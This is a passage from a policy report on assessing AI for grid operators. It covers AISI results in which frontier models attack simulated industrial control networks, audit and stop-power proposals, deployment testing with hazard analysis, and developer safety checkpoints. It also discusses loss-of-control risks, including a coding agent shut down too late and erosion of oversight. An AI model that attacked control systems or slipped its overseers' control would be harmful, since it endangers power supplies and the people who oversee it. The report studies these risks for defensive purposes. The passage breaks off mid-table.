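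| "Cooling Tower": simulated industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not completed |
| "Cooling Tower" | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Not completed |
| "Cooling Tower" | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Booz Allen's industrial laboratory | Several AI models | October 2026 | Every objective met in eight scenarios |
| "Zero Energy": simulated network with stronger security | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Not completed in any attempt |
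| "Zero Energy" | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Completed in every finished run |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 10 failures in a row are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. A report that a model "could not complete" a range is therefore weak evidence that it never would. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%, provided nobody notices the failures.

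AISI cautions that "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower" have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts, and that the model starts with access to the network. On a real network, defenders might notice the attack. "Zero Energy" partly addresses these limitations, because it has stronger security controls and AISI did not deliberately plant a route for the models to find. None of these tests establishes how often an attack on a well-run utility would succeed, but models have clearly improved on them since April.

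The same abilities help defenders. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to recreate attacks on a physical model of a water treatment plant. By the laboratory's estimate, this took three hours instead of several weeks. Although a public laboratory ran the test, the account comes from the model's developer.

For an operator that uses no AI, the most useful result may be how far the models anyone can download lag behind the best ones. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on its hacking tests, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that gap held, models as capable as April's Mythos Preview would have become downloadable between August and November 2026. AISI does not predict that open-weight models will match such a large jump that quickly. Still,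 a water company that plans security upgrades over several years has far less time to prepare than it is used to.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

A good evaluation result for one model can mislead people about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that outside experts examine the whole developer. Auditors would verify the company's safety and security claims and assess its practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. They would need access to confidential information, including training processes and decision records, and to staff for interviews.

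Brundage and colleagues give four reasons for evaluating more than a single model. A developer runs many versions at once, and an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product. Changes to the surrounding software can make an evaluation result out of date. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe when combined. A company may also protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights exposed to theft.

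They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safeguards on or off; limited internal information | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
| 2: Moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | Expected by early to mid-2026, given investment |
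| 3: High | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, sufficient to detect active deception | Not yet feasible |

The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At both levels, auditors can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. The US framework's 30 days would be enough for a short level 1 audit of a single system, but not for level 2. A government that wants more confidence would need access during training, well before the developer has a finished model.

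Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against AI risks, and those organisations could gain business from mandatory audits. The proposal's costs therefore deserve careful examination, but people who do this work are also the ones who know what developers currently refuse to show.

Most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Outsiders can hardly correct a company's account of its internal work by testing its public products.

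Developers typically grant evaluators access to their models through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, so evaluators with access do not necessarily control what they can publish. A developer may have sound reasons to withhold evidence, but when the company under assessment decides what to withhold, readers cannot check much of the conclusion.

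To address a similar problem in developers' safety reports, Khan suggests that the developer file a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and that someone other than the developer settle disputes about redactions. Brundage and colleagues likewise propose giving full audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

### Who pays, who can dismiss the evaluator and who can stop a release

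An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can stop paying. Under OpenAI's proposal, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year, and Khan objects that the auditor would depend on the company for its fee. Rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer choose them would help. Brundage and colleagues would add mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for other ways of paying auditors but do not settle on one.

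*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing an independent team inside each frontier laboratory with the same access as employees. Participating laboratories would pay into a pooled fund run by an independent body, which does not yet exist. The person with the power to stop a laboratory's work would not report to its chief executive, so the laboratory could not dismiss them.

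A concern would go first to a named senior person in the laboratory, then to its board and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the final step, the team could halt any action on a short, published list. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three: starting a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that its plan does not let evaluators stop anything.

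Rosenbacke and colleagues take bank supervision as their model. Bank supervisors can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. This approach failed at Credit Suisse, which collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over the bank and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want laboratories to state whether anyone has ever used or tested a stop.

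The power to stop training and release would initially rest on a contract. This is its weak point, because a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and conclude that lasting oversight will need legislation. They also propose that the stops take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, so that the first to join does not lose ground to its competitors.

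For now, the proposal is only that laboratories publish information such as who holds each power and who can override it, how long each new generation of models took to build, and how long an independent team took to check it. A laboratory could do this next week, and a utility could ask for it before signing a contract. The case for the wider scheme rests largely on analogies with older institutions, which faced slower technologies. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

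Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a missed deadline would let the developer go ahead. The developer would publish its response to CAISI's findings. OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to preserve iterative deployment, in which developers release successive versions and learn from their use.

Khan accepts that keeping a government censor out of releases is a legitimate aim, and thinks disclosure and liability would suffice for most harms. They would not suffice for the worst ones, because a lawsuit cannot undo a catastrophe. Because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission after a missed deadline with a time-limited extension. This seems a better default for models that could help attack a power grid, but Congress would need to limit the number of extensions.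 Otherwise, an underfunded agency could block a model indefinitely without deciding to.

The effect of even a firm power to block deployments would depend on what the evaluators measure. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop important measures together with developers and rely on their data. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, and wants the public body to have the final say over published methods. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail their tests. Developers therefore disagree about the most important design choice, which is whether the government can block a deployment.

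### What a model evaluation cannot tell an operator

None of the evaluations described so far would have found the outdated layout note in the hypothetical transmission company's documents. Evaluators test a developer's model, but the company uses a vendor's assistant, which adds instructions, filters, a search function and the company's own records to the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changing any of these components can alter how a system behaves, even when the model stays the same. The vendor might also send simple questions to a cheaper model that no independent body has tested.

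The evaluators also do not measure what the company needs to know. A hacking test measures whether a model can break into a network, but control room operators need correct advice during a flood of alarms. A model that is bad at hacking could still recommend opening the wrong line, and an evaluator in London or Washington cannot find out whether a tired engineer would check that recommendation against live measurements.

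The company can still make some use of an evaluation by asking the vendor which version of the model the evaluators tested, when and with which safeguards, and whether the product runs on that version. The two results for Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower" show why a model's name is not enough. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. The company could similarly require in its contract that the vendor give notice before changing the model, the search function or the assistant's access to tools.

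OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and that evaluators assess each system as deployed, with its safeguards and controls. A utility could adopt the same purchasing rule without waiting for Congress. The rule would have to include the words "as deployed", because otherwise a vendor could satisfy it with a report on the underlying model alone.

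## Testing an AI system in the service where it will run

A model that has passed an independent evaluation still needs deployment testing. At the hypothetical transmission company, this testing has to cover the vendor's software, the company's documents and live alarms, and the engineer reading the screen together. Testing each separately would not be enough, because the lines overloaded on the night of the storm even though the search function, the model and the engineer each performed as they should.

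### Why laboratory results do not carry over

Security researchers and infrastructure operators work under different conditions, which leads to what Thapa and colleagues call a research-practice mismatch. Researchers typically assume that they can repeat an experiment offline, with a known dataset, a clearly bounded system and an attacker of limited ability. Operators run services they cannot stop, with short windows for testing, old equipment, incomplete measurements and components that vendors won't let them inspect. They also tolerate few false alarms, so a detector that scores well on a benchmark may be useless in a control room.

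The mismatch affects all five of the paper's risk dimensions. For control authority, researchers often count human oversight as present if the design includes it, whether or not staff could exercise it under pressure. For cross-system propagation, testbeds usually model a single system, although the worst failures spread to other systems.

Good ideas can also be hard to put into practice in the control room. A principle such as "human oversight" does not specify when to escalate a decision or how to undo a change while the service is running. Frameworks assign responsibility differently, so it may be unclear who approves a model update. Thapa and colleagues base this account on published research rather than side-by-side trials. Their account helps an operator decide what to test, but does not predict how much worse a product will perform in service.

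### What the joint guidance asks of operators

CISA and its partners want the chief executive and the head of information security to commit to governing AI, along with the cybersecurity team and engineers who know the control systems. The company should settle who is responsible for what before anything goes wrong, and audit the arrangement regularly.

The agencies also want operators to define what a system is for. Their fictional example is a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its accuracy requirements are only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". An operator that copied this example would have numerical targets for the tool's benefits but no numerical limit on its errors. Measuring the benefits is still worthwhile, because many AI investments may not produce any. *Cognito Framework Workbook*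 (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators from Idaho National Laboratory, cites industry data in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on AI investments.

The guidance advises operators to negotiate contracts that require vendors to explain their products' AI features, disclose where the models run and supply a list of software components. Operators should also control when AI features are on or off, and ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. For the transmission company, the most valuable term is probably one that requires the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice. Without it, the company might not learn of a fault that had appeared at another utility until the same fault occurred in its own system.

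The agencies advise operators to begin testing on equipment set aside for that purpose, where they can repeat rough simulations quickly. Operators should then move to more realistic systems that are still separate from the live service, including "hardware in the loop", which connects real devices to a simulated process. They should continue in the live service only after "sufficient" testing on these separate systems. The agencies do not define "sufficient", and they acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office computing, so each operator has to set its own criteria for passing.

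### Hazard analysis

In the first stage, the company lists on paper the outcomes it must prevent and turns them into conditions it can test. One method for doing this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which covers unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. This makes it useful for analyzing accidents that could happen even if every component worked correctly.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent used inside a generic AI laboratory. They started with a loss, identified a hazardous state that could lead to it, and set a constraint that rules out that state. A second constraint specified what must happen if the first was violated. They then looked for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too late, and their causes. The table applies the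 same steps to the transmission company.

| Step | Coding agent (Carlucci and colleagues) | Control-room assistant (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | People lose control of the laboratory's code or infrastructure | Customers lose power |
| Hazard | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | The assistant bases a switching recommendation on a layout that differs from the real one |
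| First constraint | Safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times | The assistant may show a switching recommendation only if its layout matches live breaker positions |
| Second constraint | The system must detect a mismatch, then upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model | The system must detect a mismatch, withdraw the recommendation and alert the engineer within five seconds |
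| Unsafe control action | The safety team shuts down the agent too late | The engineer opens a line while a parallel line is out for repair |
| Possible causes | Slow approval procedure; delayed warning signal | Outdated note; a live check that staff skip during an alarm flood |

Testers can check the first two constraints in the right-hand column, but not a general requirement such as "The assistant must be reliable." For the first, they can plant 100 outdated notes in a copy of the company's documents and count how many bad recommendations reach the screen. For the second, they can use a stopwatch.

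Two other findings from the coding agent also apply here. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation alongside its code tends to confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently, even with plenty of time. The engineer who sees a recommendation with the correct procedure attached is in a similar position. Carlucci and colleagues also describe how people gradually come to judge an agent's later work against its own earlier output. The assistant's mistaken summary, filed in the ticket system and later retrieved, is a small example.

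The method depends heavily on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly find different hazards. They worked from public documents, used a language model to suggest causes, and did not confirm that any of the hazards occurs in practice. The transmission company has the operating records they lacked, and it should include control-room staff in the analysis to say which checks people skip.

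This stage ends when every hazard has a constraint, a test, a pass mark and a named person who can halt the trial. It is easy to forget to name that person. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks of AI developers included a named authority that could expand an AI system's deployment but none that could reduce it.

### Tests before anyone acts on the advice

#### Offline tests on past events

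The company next replays old incidents, say 300 well-documented ones in which staff considered switching, and scores what the assistant would have recommended. It must restore its documents to their state at the time of each incident, because a ticket written afterwards would reveal the answer. It should also ask whether the vendor used any of these incidents to train or adjust the product. It should score each recommendation by calculating the current on each line after the proposed action, rather than by comparing it with the engineer's choice, since the engineer on duty may have made a mistake or chosen one of several safe options.

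The stage ends when the assistant gets through all 300 incidents without an unsafe recommendation and gives useful advice in an agreed share of them. Without the second condition, an assistant that always declined to answer would pass. If the assistant makes an unsafe recommendation, it goes back to the vendor, and the repaired version must be tested on a new set of incidents because the vendor could otherwise fix only the cases that failed.

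#### Tests on a simulated network

Control-room staff then use the assistant on the kind of simulator that utilities already use for training. Testers add alarm floods, missing measurements and tampered documents. They also switch off the assistant partway through some exercises to see whether staff can carry on without it.

This is the first test of the engineer and the assistant together. Suppose the assistant gives unsafe advice in 60 exercises and staff catch it in 57, missing one in 20. If the assistant is wrong once in 100 incidents, and its errors are unrelated to the staff's misses, an unsafe action can be expected once in 2,000 incidents. But a bad storm makes both failures more likely. Staff in an exercise may also be unusually alert because they expect a trick.

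The company moves to the next stage when teams with the assistant make no more unsafe decisions than teams without it, and when no planted error gets past both the staff and the live calculation. Unaided teams are the baseline because people also make mistakes in an alarm flood. If the assistant reduces those mistakes, delaying its use for further testing allows more of them to happen.

#### A silent period

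The assistant then runs on live data, but nobody acts on its advice. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The advice is best hidden from the people on shift, because they cannot easily ignore a recommendation once they have read it. A separate team reviews the results the next day.

Live operation exposes problems that a simulator may not reproduce, such as a measurement feed that lags by two minutes. CISA and its partners recommend logging the AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps under an identity separate from any human or ordinary machine account. They also advise operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 groups of alarms involve a real fault, and the system flags all 10 plus 2% of the rest. About 20 of its 30 flags are false, although it classified 98% of the groups correctly.

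The company should set the length of this stage by the number of incidents rather than weeks, because almost any product can get through a spring with few incidents. It might require 100 incidents, including at least one major storm, with no unsafe recommendation that the live check would have let through. The silent period still cannot show how staff would respond to the advice, or how following it would have affected the grid.

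### The arithmetic of rare failures

If the assistant gives no unsafe advice in *n* trials, that only puts an upper bound on its failure rate. Suppose the trials are independent and the assistant has the same probability *p* of giving unsafe advice in each. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher failure rate would make the clean record less likely still. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

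By this rule, 300 clean replays show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the company has 100 relevant incidents a year, a silent period long enough to collect them would last 30 years. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

Functional-safety standards set some targets far beyond this. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The target for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, is a probability of failure each time it has to act. For equipment in frequent or continuous use, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table gives the upper limit for each level and the failure-free record needed to show it by testing alone.

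| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean operation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | About 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | About 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The assistant is an adviser, not a shutdown system, so these targets are only a point of comparison. Instead of running tests for 3,400 years, makers of conventional safety equipment combine failure data for individual components with redundancy and strict software development rules. Nobody has comparable component data for a language model, and an engineer cannot check its weights line by line.

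Trials of an AI system are also seldom independent. Suppose the company collects 3,000 recommendations without an error, 300 from each of 10 storms. If the usual cause of bad advice is an outdated note, the recommendations within a storm will tend to be all good or all bad. The company then has closer to 10 trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 26% instead of 0.1%. Asking the same question 3,000 times has a similar flaw, because it mostly measures the randomness in the model's answers to that one question.

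The trials also aren't usually representative. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, presents machine learning as a way to help staff decide faster in critical moments. Such moments are rare, so few trials include them. If 2,970 of the 3,000 clean trials took place in calm weather and 30 in storms, the upper bound on the failure rate in storms is still almost 10%. Attackers also look for inputs that testers missed. The grid and the product change over time, so old trials gradually stop being representative of the system in use.

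More testing helps, but it can't close a gap this large. A better approach is to make the service depend less on the assistant being right. If the assistant recommends an unsafe action in 1 in 100 incidents, and a separate calculation from live measurements misses 1 in 100 of those actions, an unsafe action gets through in 1 in 10,000 incidents, provided the two fail independently. The company could support each 1-in-100 figure with about 300 trials without a failure. It would then have to show that the calculation and the assistant share no data that could mislead both, which engineers can investigate directly by examining the design.

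### Limited use and wider use

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. The operator restricts what the AI system can do, what it can connect to and how much damage it can cause. To do this, the operator grants narrow permissions, requires human approval, ensures changes can be reversed and separates software that advises from software that acts.

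At the transmission company, limited use might mean running the assistant in one control room, on weekdays, with two engineers present. It can read data but not change it. It may recommend switching only where a wrong action would still leave the remaining lines within their limits, and only after the live calculation agrees. The engineers can turn it off without calling the vendor.

The CSIRO paper gives five assurance criteria for judging whether a safeguard will stay useful under such conditions. The tests in the last column are invented.

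| Criterion | What researchers often measure | What an operator needs | A test at the transmission company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection-to-containment latency | Accuracy and speed of a detector | Time from unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment | Time how long staff take to block a planted bad recommendation |
| Explainability and interpretability | Explanations of the model's output after the fact | Enough information to trust, escalate or override advice under pressure | See whether engineers can find the outdated source within a minute |
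| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to one type of attack at a time | Acceptable safety under combined attacks | Tamper with a manual during an alarm flood |
| Supply-chain risk mitigation | Proof of where components came from | Inventory, control over updates and rapid rollback | Restore last month's version of the product and documents |
| Incident response | Separate logging and recovery measures | Quarantine, preserved evidence and continued service | Reconstruct which passages led to a given recommendation |

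The first criterion needs adjusting for power lines because a switching mistake leaves hardly any time for correction. Timing has to start when the recommendation appears, and containment has to come before the switching. The fourth criterion is limited because, as Thapa and colleagues themselves point out, knowing a component's origin does not prove that it behaves safely.

None of the criteria sets a passing threshold. For example, the company might end the period of limited use after six months and 50 switching recommendations if no unsafe recommendation reached an engineer. If one did, the assistant would return to the silent period. An assistant should also return to the silent period if engineers accept its advice every time within seconds, even if the advice has been good, because their approval no longer works as a check.

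The company should expand use of the system one condition at a time, such as night shifts, then a second control room, then storms. It has to collect new evidence for each, because success on weekday afternoons is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a storm at 3 a.m. This stage has no natural end. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which a service returns to its non-AI systems. The company should also repeat earlier tests when the model is updated.

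Safeguards can also weaken through a series of reasonable changes that each reduce the margin for error. In what Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift, exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and the volume of work grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. The company can watch for this by tracking the number and age of exceptions in force and the number of recommendations per engineer.

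### How electricity, nuclear and aviation bodies approach AI

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the continent's main power grid, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in 2024. In March 2026, Texas RE (2026), one of NERC's six regional partners, scheduled an industry session on grid uses of AI and ways to reduce their risks.

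NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) reviews the mandatory security standards. Its summary concludes that the industry has changed faster than the standards, and that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now falls outside the standards' medium- and high-impact categories. Its top control themes are multi-factor authentication, basic cyber hygiene and protection of data on public networks. These would make it harder to tamper with the assistant, but would not test its advice. The roadmap also proposes giving higher priority to a project on third-party cloud services, which matters to any utility whose AI vendor runs the model remotely.

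Existing standards may miss changes in an AI product. CIP-010, NERC's standard for managing changes to computer systems, requires utilities to keep a baseline of items such as installed software and open network ports. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor can alter a tool's behaviour by updating its model, without changing anything in that baseline. The firm sells advice on this subject, but the point is plausible because a model on the vendor's servers is not software installed at the utility.

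Nuclear regulators' rules already demand extensive evidence. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found its regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence", as one of the agency's data scientists put it in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), but the agency's more detailed guides have gaps. According to Nuclear Engineering International, AI systems may need extra testing before operation, and thorough cybersecurity testing even if they perform no safety function. Testing cybersecurity regardless of function would help the transmission company, whose vendor could otherwise avoid scrutiny by calling the assistant a productivity tool.

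The NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts have also published joint principles. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines cover AI use in the nuclear sector* reports that these cover managing AI according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure. MeriTalk reports that the regulators acknowledge fast AI development is "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow, methodical process for making changes. The NRC included progress on AI regulatory considerations in the agenda of a September 2026 workshop.

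Aviation has moved furthest towards rules written specifically for AI. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) was consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which respond to the EU's AI Act and are meant to maintain the current level of safety. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The agency also wants to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, which resembles the limited-use stage.

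EASA sorts AI into three levels in its technical guidance. Level 1 assists a person, level 2 cooperates with one, and level 3 covers advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. The transmission company's assistant would probably be level 1, although acting on its advice could still black out a region. A regulator applying these levels to the grid would therefore have to combine them with the consequences of failure, as the nuclear regulators do. EASA does describe its approach as risk-based, and it warns that people may trust a system's output too much or too little.

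The transmission company could combine the three approaches now by taking the extra testing before operation from the nuclear industry and the levels of autonomy from aviation, and using its existing NERC procedures to control who can change the assistant's documents. It would still have to choose its own pass marks, and it has a commercial interest in choosing ones that the assistant can meet. An outside body could review those choices before limited use begins, while they are still easy to change.

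## Checkpoints triggered by new capabilities or by changes to a system

An AI system can change after it has passed its tests. The developer may train a stronger model, the vendor may switch the model behind its product, or the operator may let the system do more. A checkpoint stops development, release or use at such a point until the responsible parties have met stated conditions.

### The parts of a checkpoint

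The designer of a checkpoint has to specify five things: the quantity to measure, the threshold, who does the measuring, what stops when the threshold is crossed, and what evidence lets work resume. In a hypothetical rule for developers, a government institute measures a model's time horizon on hacking tasks at 80% reliability. If the horizon is longer than 16 hours, the developer may not release the model until the institute has spent four weeks trying to get past its safeguards and failed. Without that last condition, the developer could declare its own safeguards adequate and release the model right away.

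Events such as a model update, a new tool or more autonomy trigger checkpoints for operators. The trigger is often a simple fact, such as whether the vendor has changed the model, so the operator relies more on the vendor to report changes honestly than on laboratory tests. The operator needs its own checkpoint even when the developer has one. A new model might be no better at hacking than its predecessor, and so not concern the developer, but read the hypothetical transmission company's layout notes less accurately.

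### What developers have promised

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and respond to severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, covers twelve of these policies as they stood in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight do so for halting development. Nine specify when or how often evaluations take place, and seven commit the company to bringing out a model's full ability. Only the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all five elements.

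OpenAI's policy, one of the clearer examples, has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then requires safeguards before deployment. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route with no ready precedent, and safeguards are then required even during development. Meta promises in its policy to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's policy, by contrast, describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

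That kind of wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so most of the companies could improve a great deal by adopting existing practices.

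The frameworks are weakest in areas that checkpoints depend on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification.

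These scores are based on written policies, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the co-authors, Siméon Campos, led the earlier paper that supplied the benchmark. But outsiders have little other evidence of whether a company will stop, and they can easily check the complaint about vague wording by reading the policies.

Legislators have started to build on these documents. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that the meaning of "violation" remains legally unclear. Fining companies for violating their own frameworks also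 gives them a reason to commit to less, unless the law sets minimum requirements.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic based its statement on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

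A trigger that includes forecasts can take effect before the danger arrives, but it is hard for anyone outside the developer to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August.

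Other developers could measure the same thing more openly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. A checkpoint could combine the first two, allowing a developer to hand more research to AI only while its oversight keeps up. The developer would still supply the figures, which is one reason to give outside evaluators access to the underlying records.

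### A waiting period before AI improves AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the frontier more generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions: that states remain free to go beyond the federal rules in most areas, and that a company that complies with the rules still be liable for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care.

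Under a proposed speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but under most forecasts researchers would still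 have a nearly as capable model to work with during the wait.

Critics who want a much longer delay find this inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which self-improving AI needs six more generations of models, so six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Because that is longer than the US lead over China, he thinks it would require an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits of AI.

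A fixed wait is easy to enforce because an inspector needs only two dates and a record of who used the model. But work can resume when the wait ends, whatever the evaluators have found. The wait also restricts only the developer's own research, so a vendor could build the new model into a control-room product in the meantime.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a limit on capability itself, based on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better prediction.

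In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He expects further transformative capabilities once the logarithm of perplexity (the loss) falls to roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

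Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made shared limits company policy. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

| Checkpoint | Quantity | Threshold | Who measures | What stops | What lets work resume |
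|---|---|---|---|---|---|
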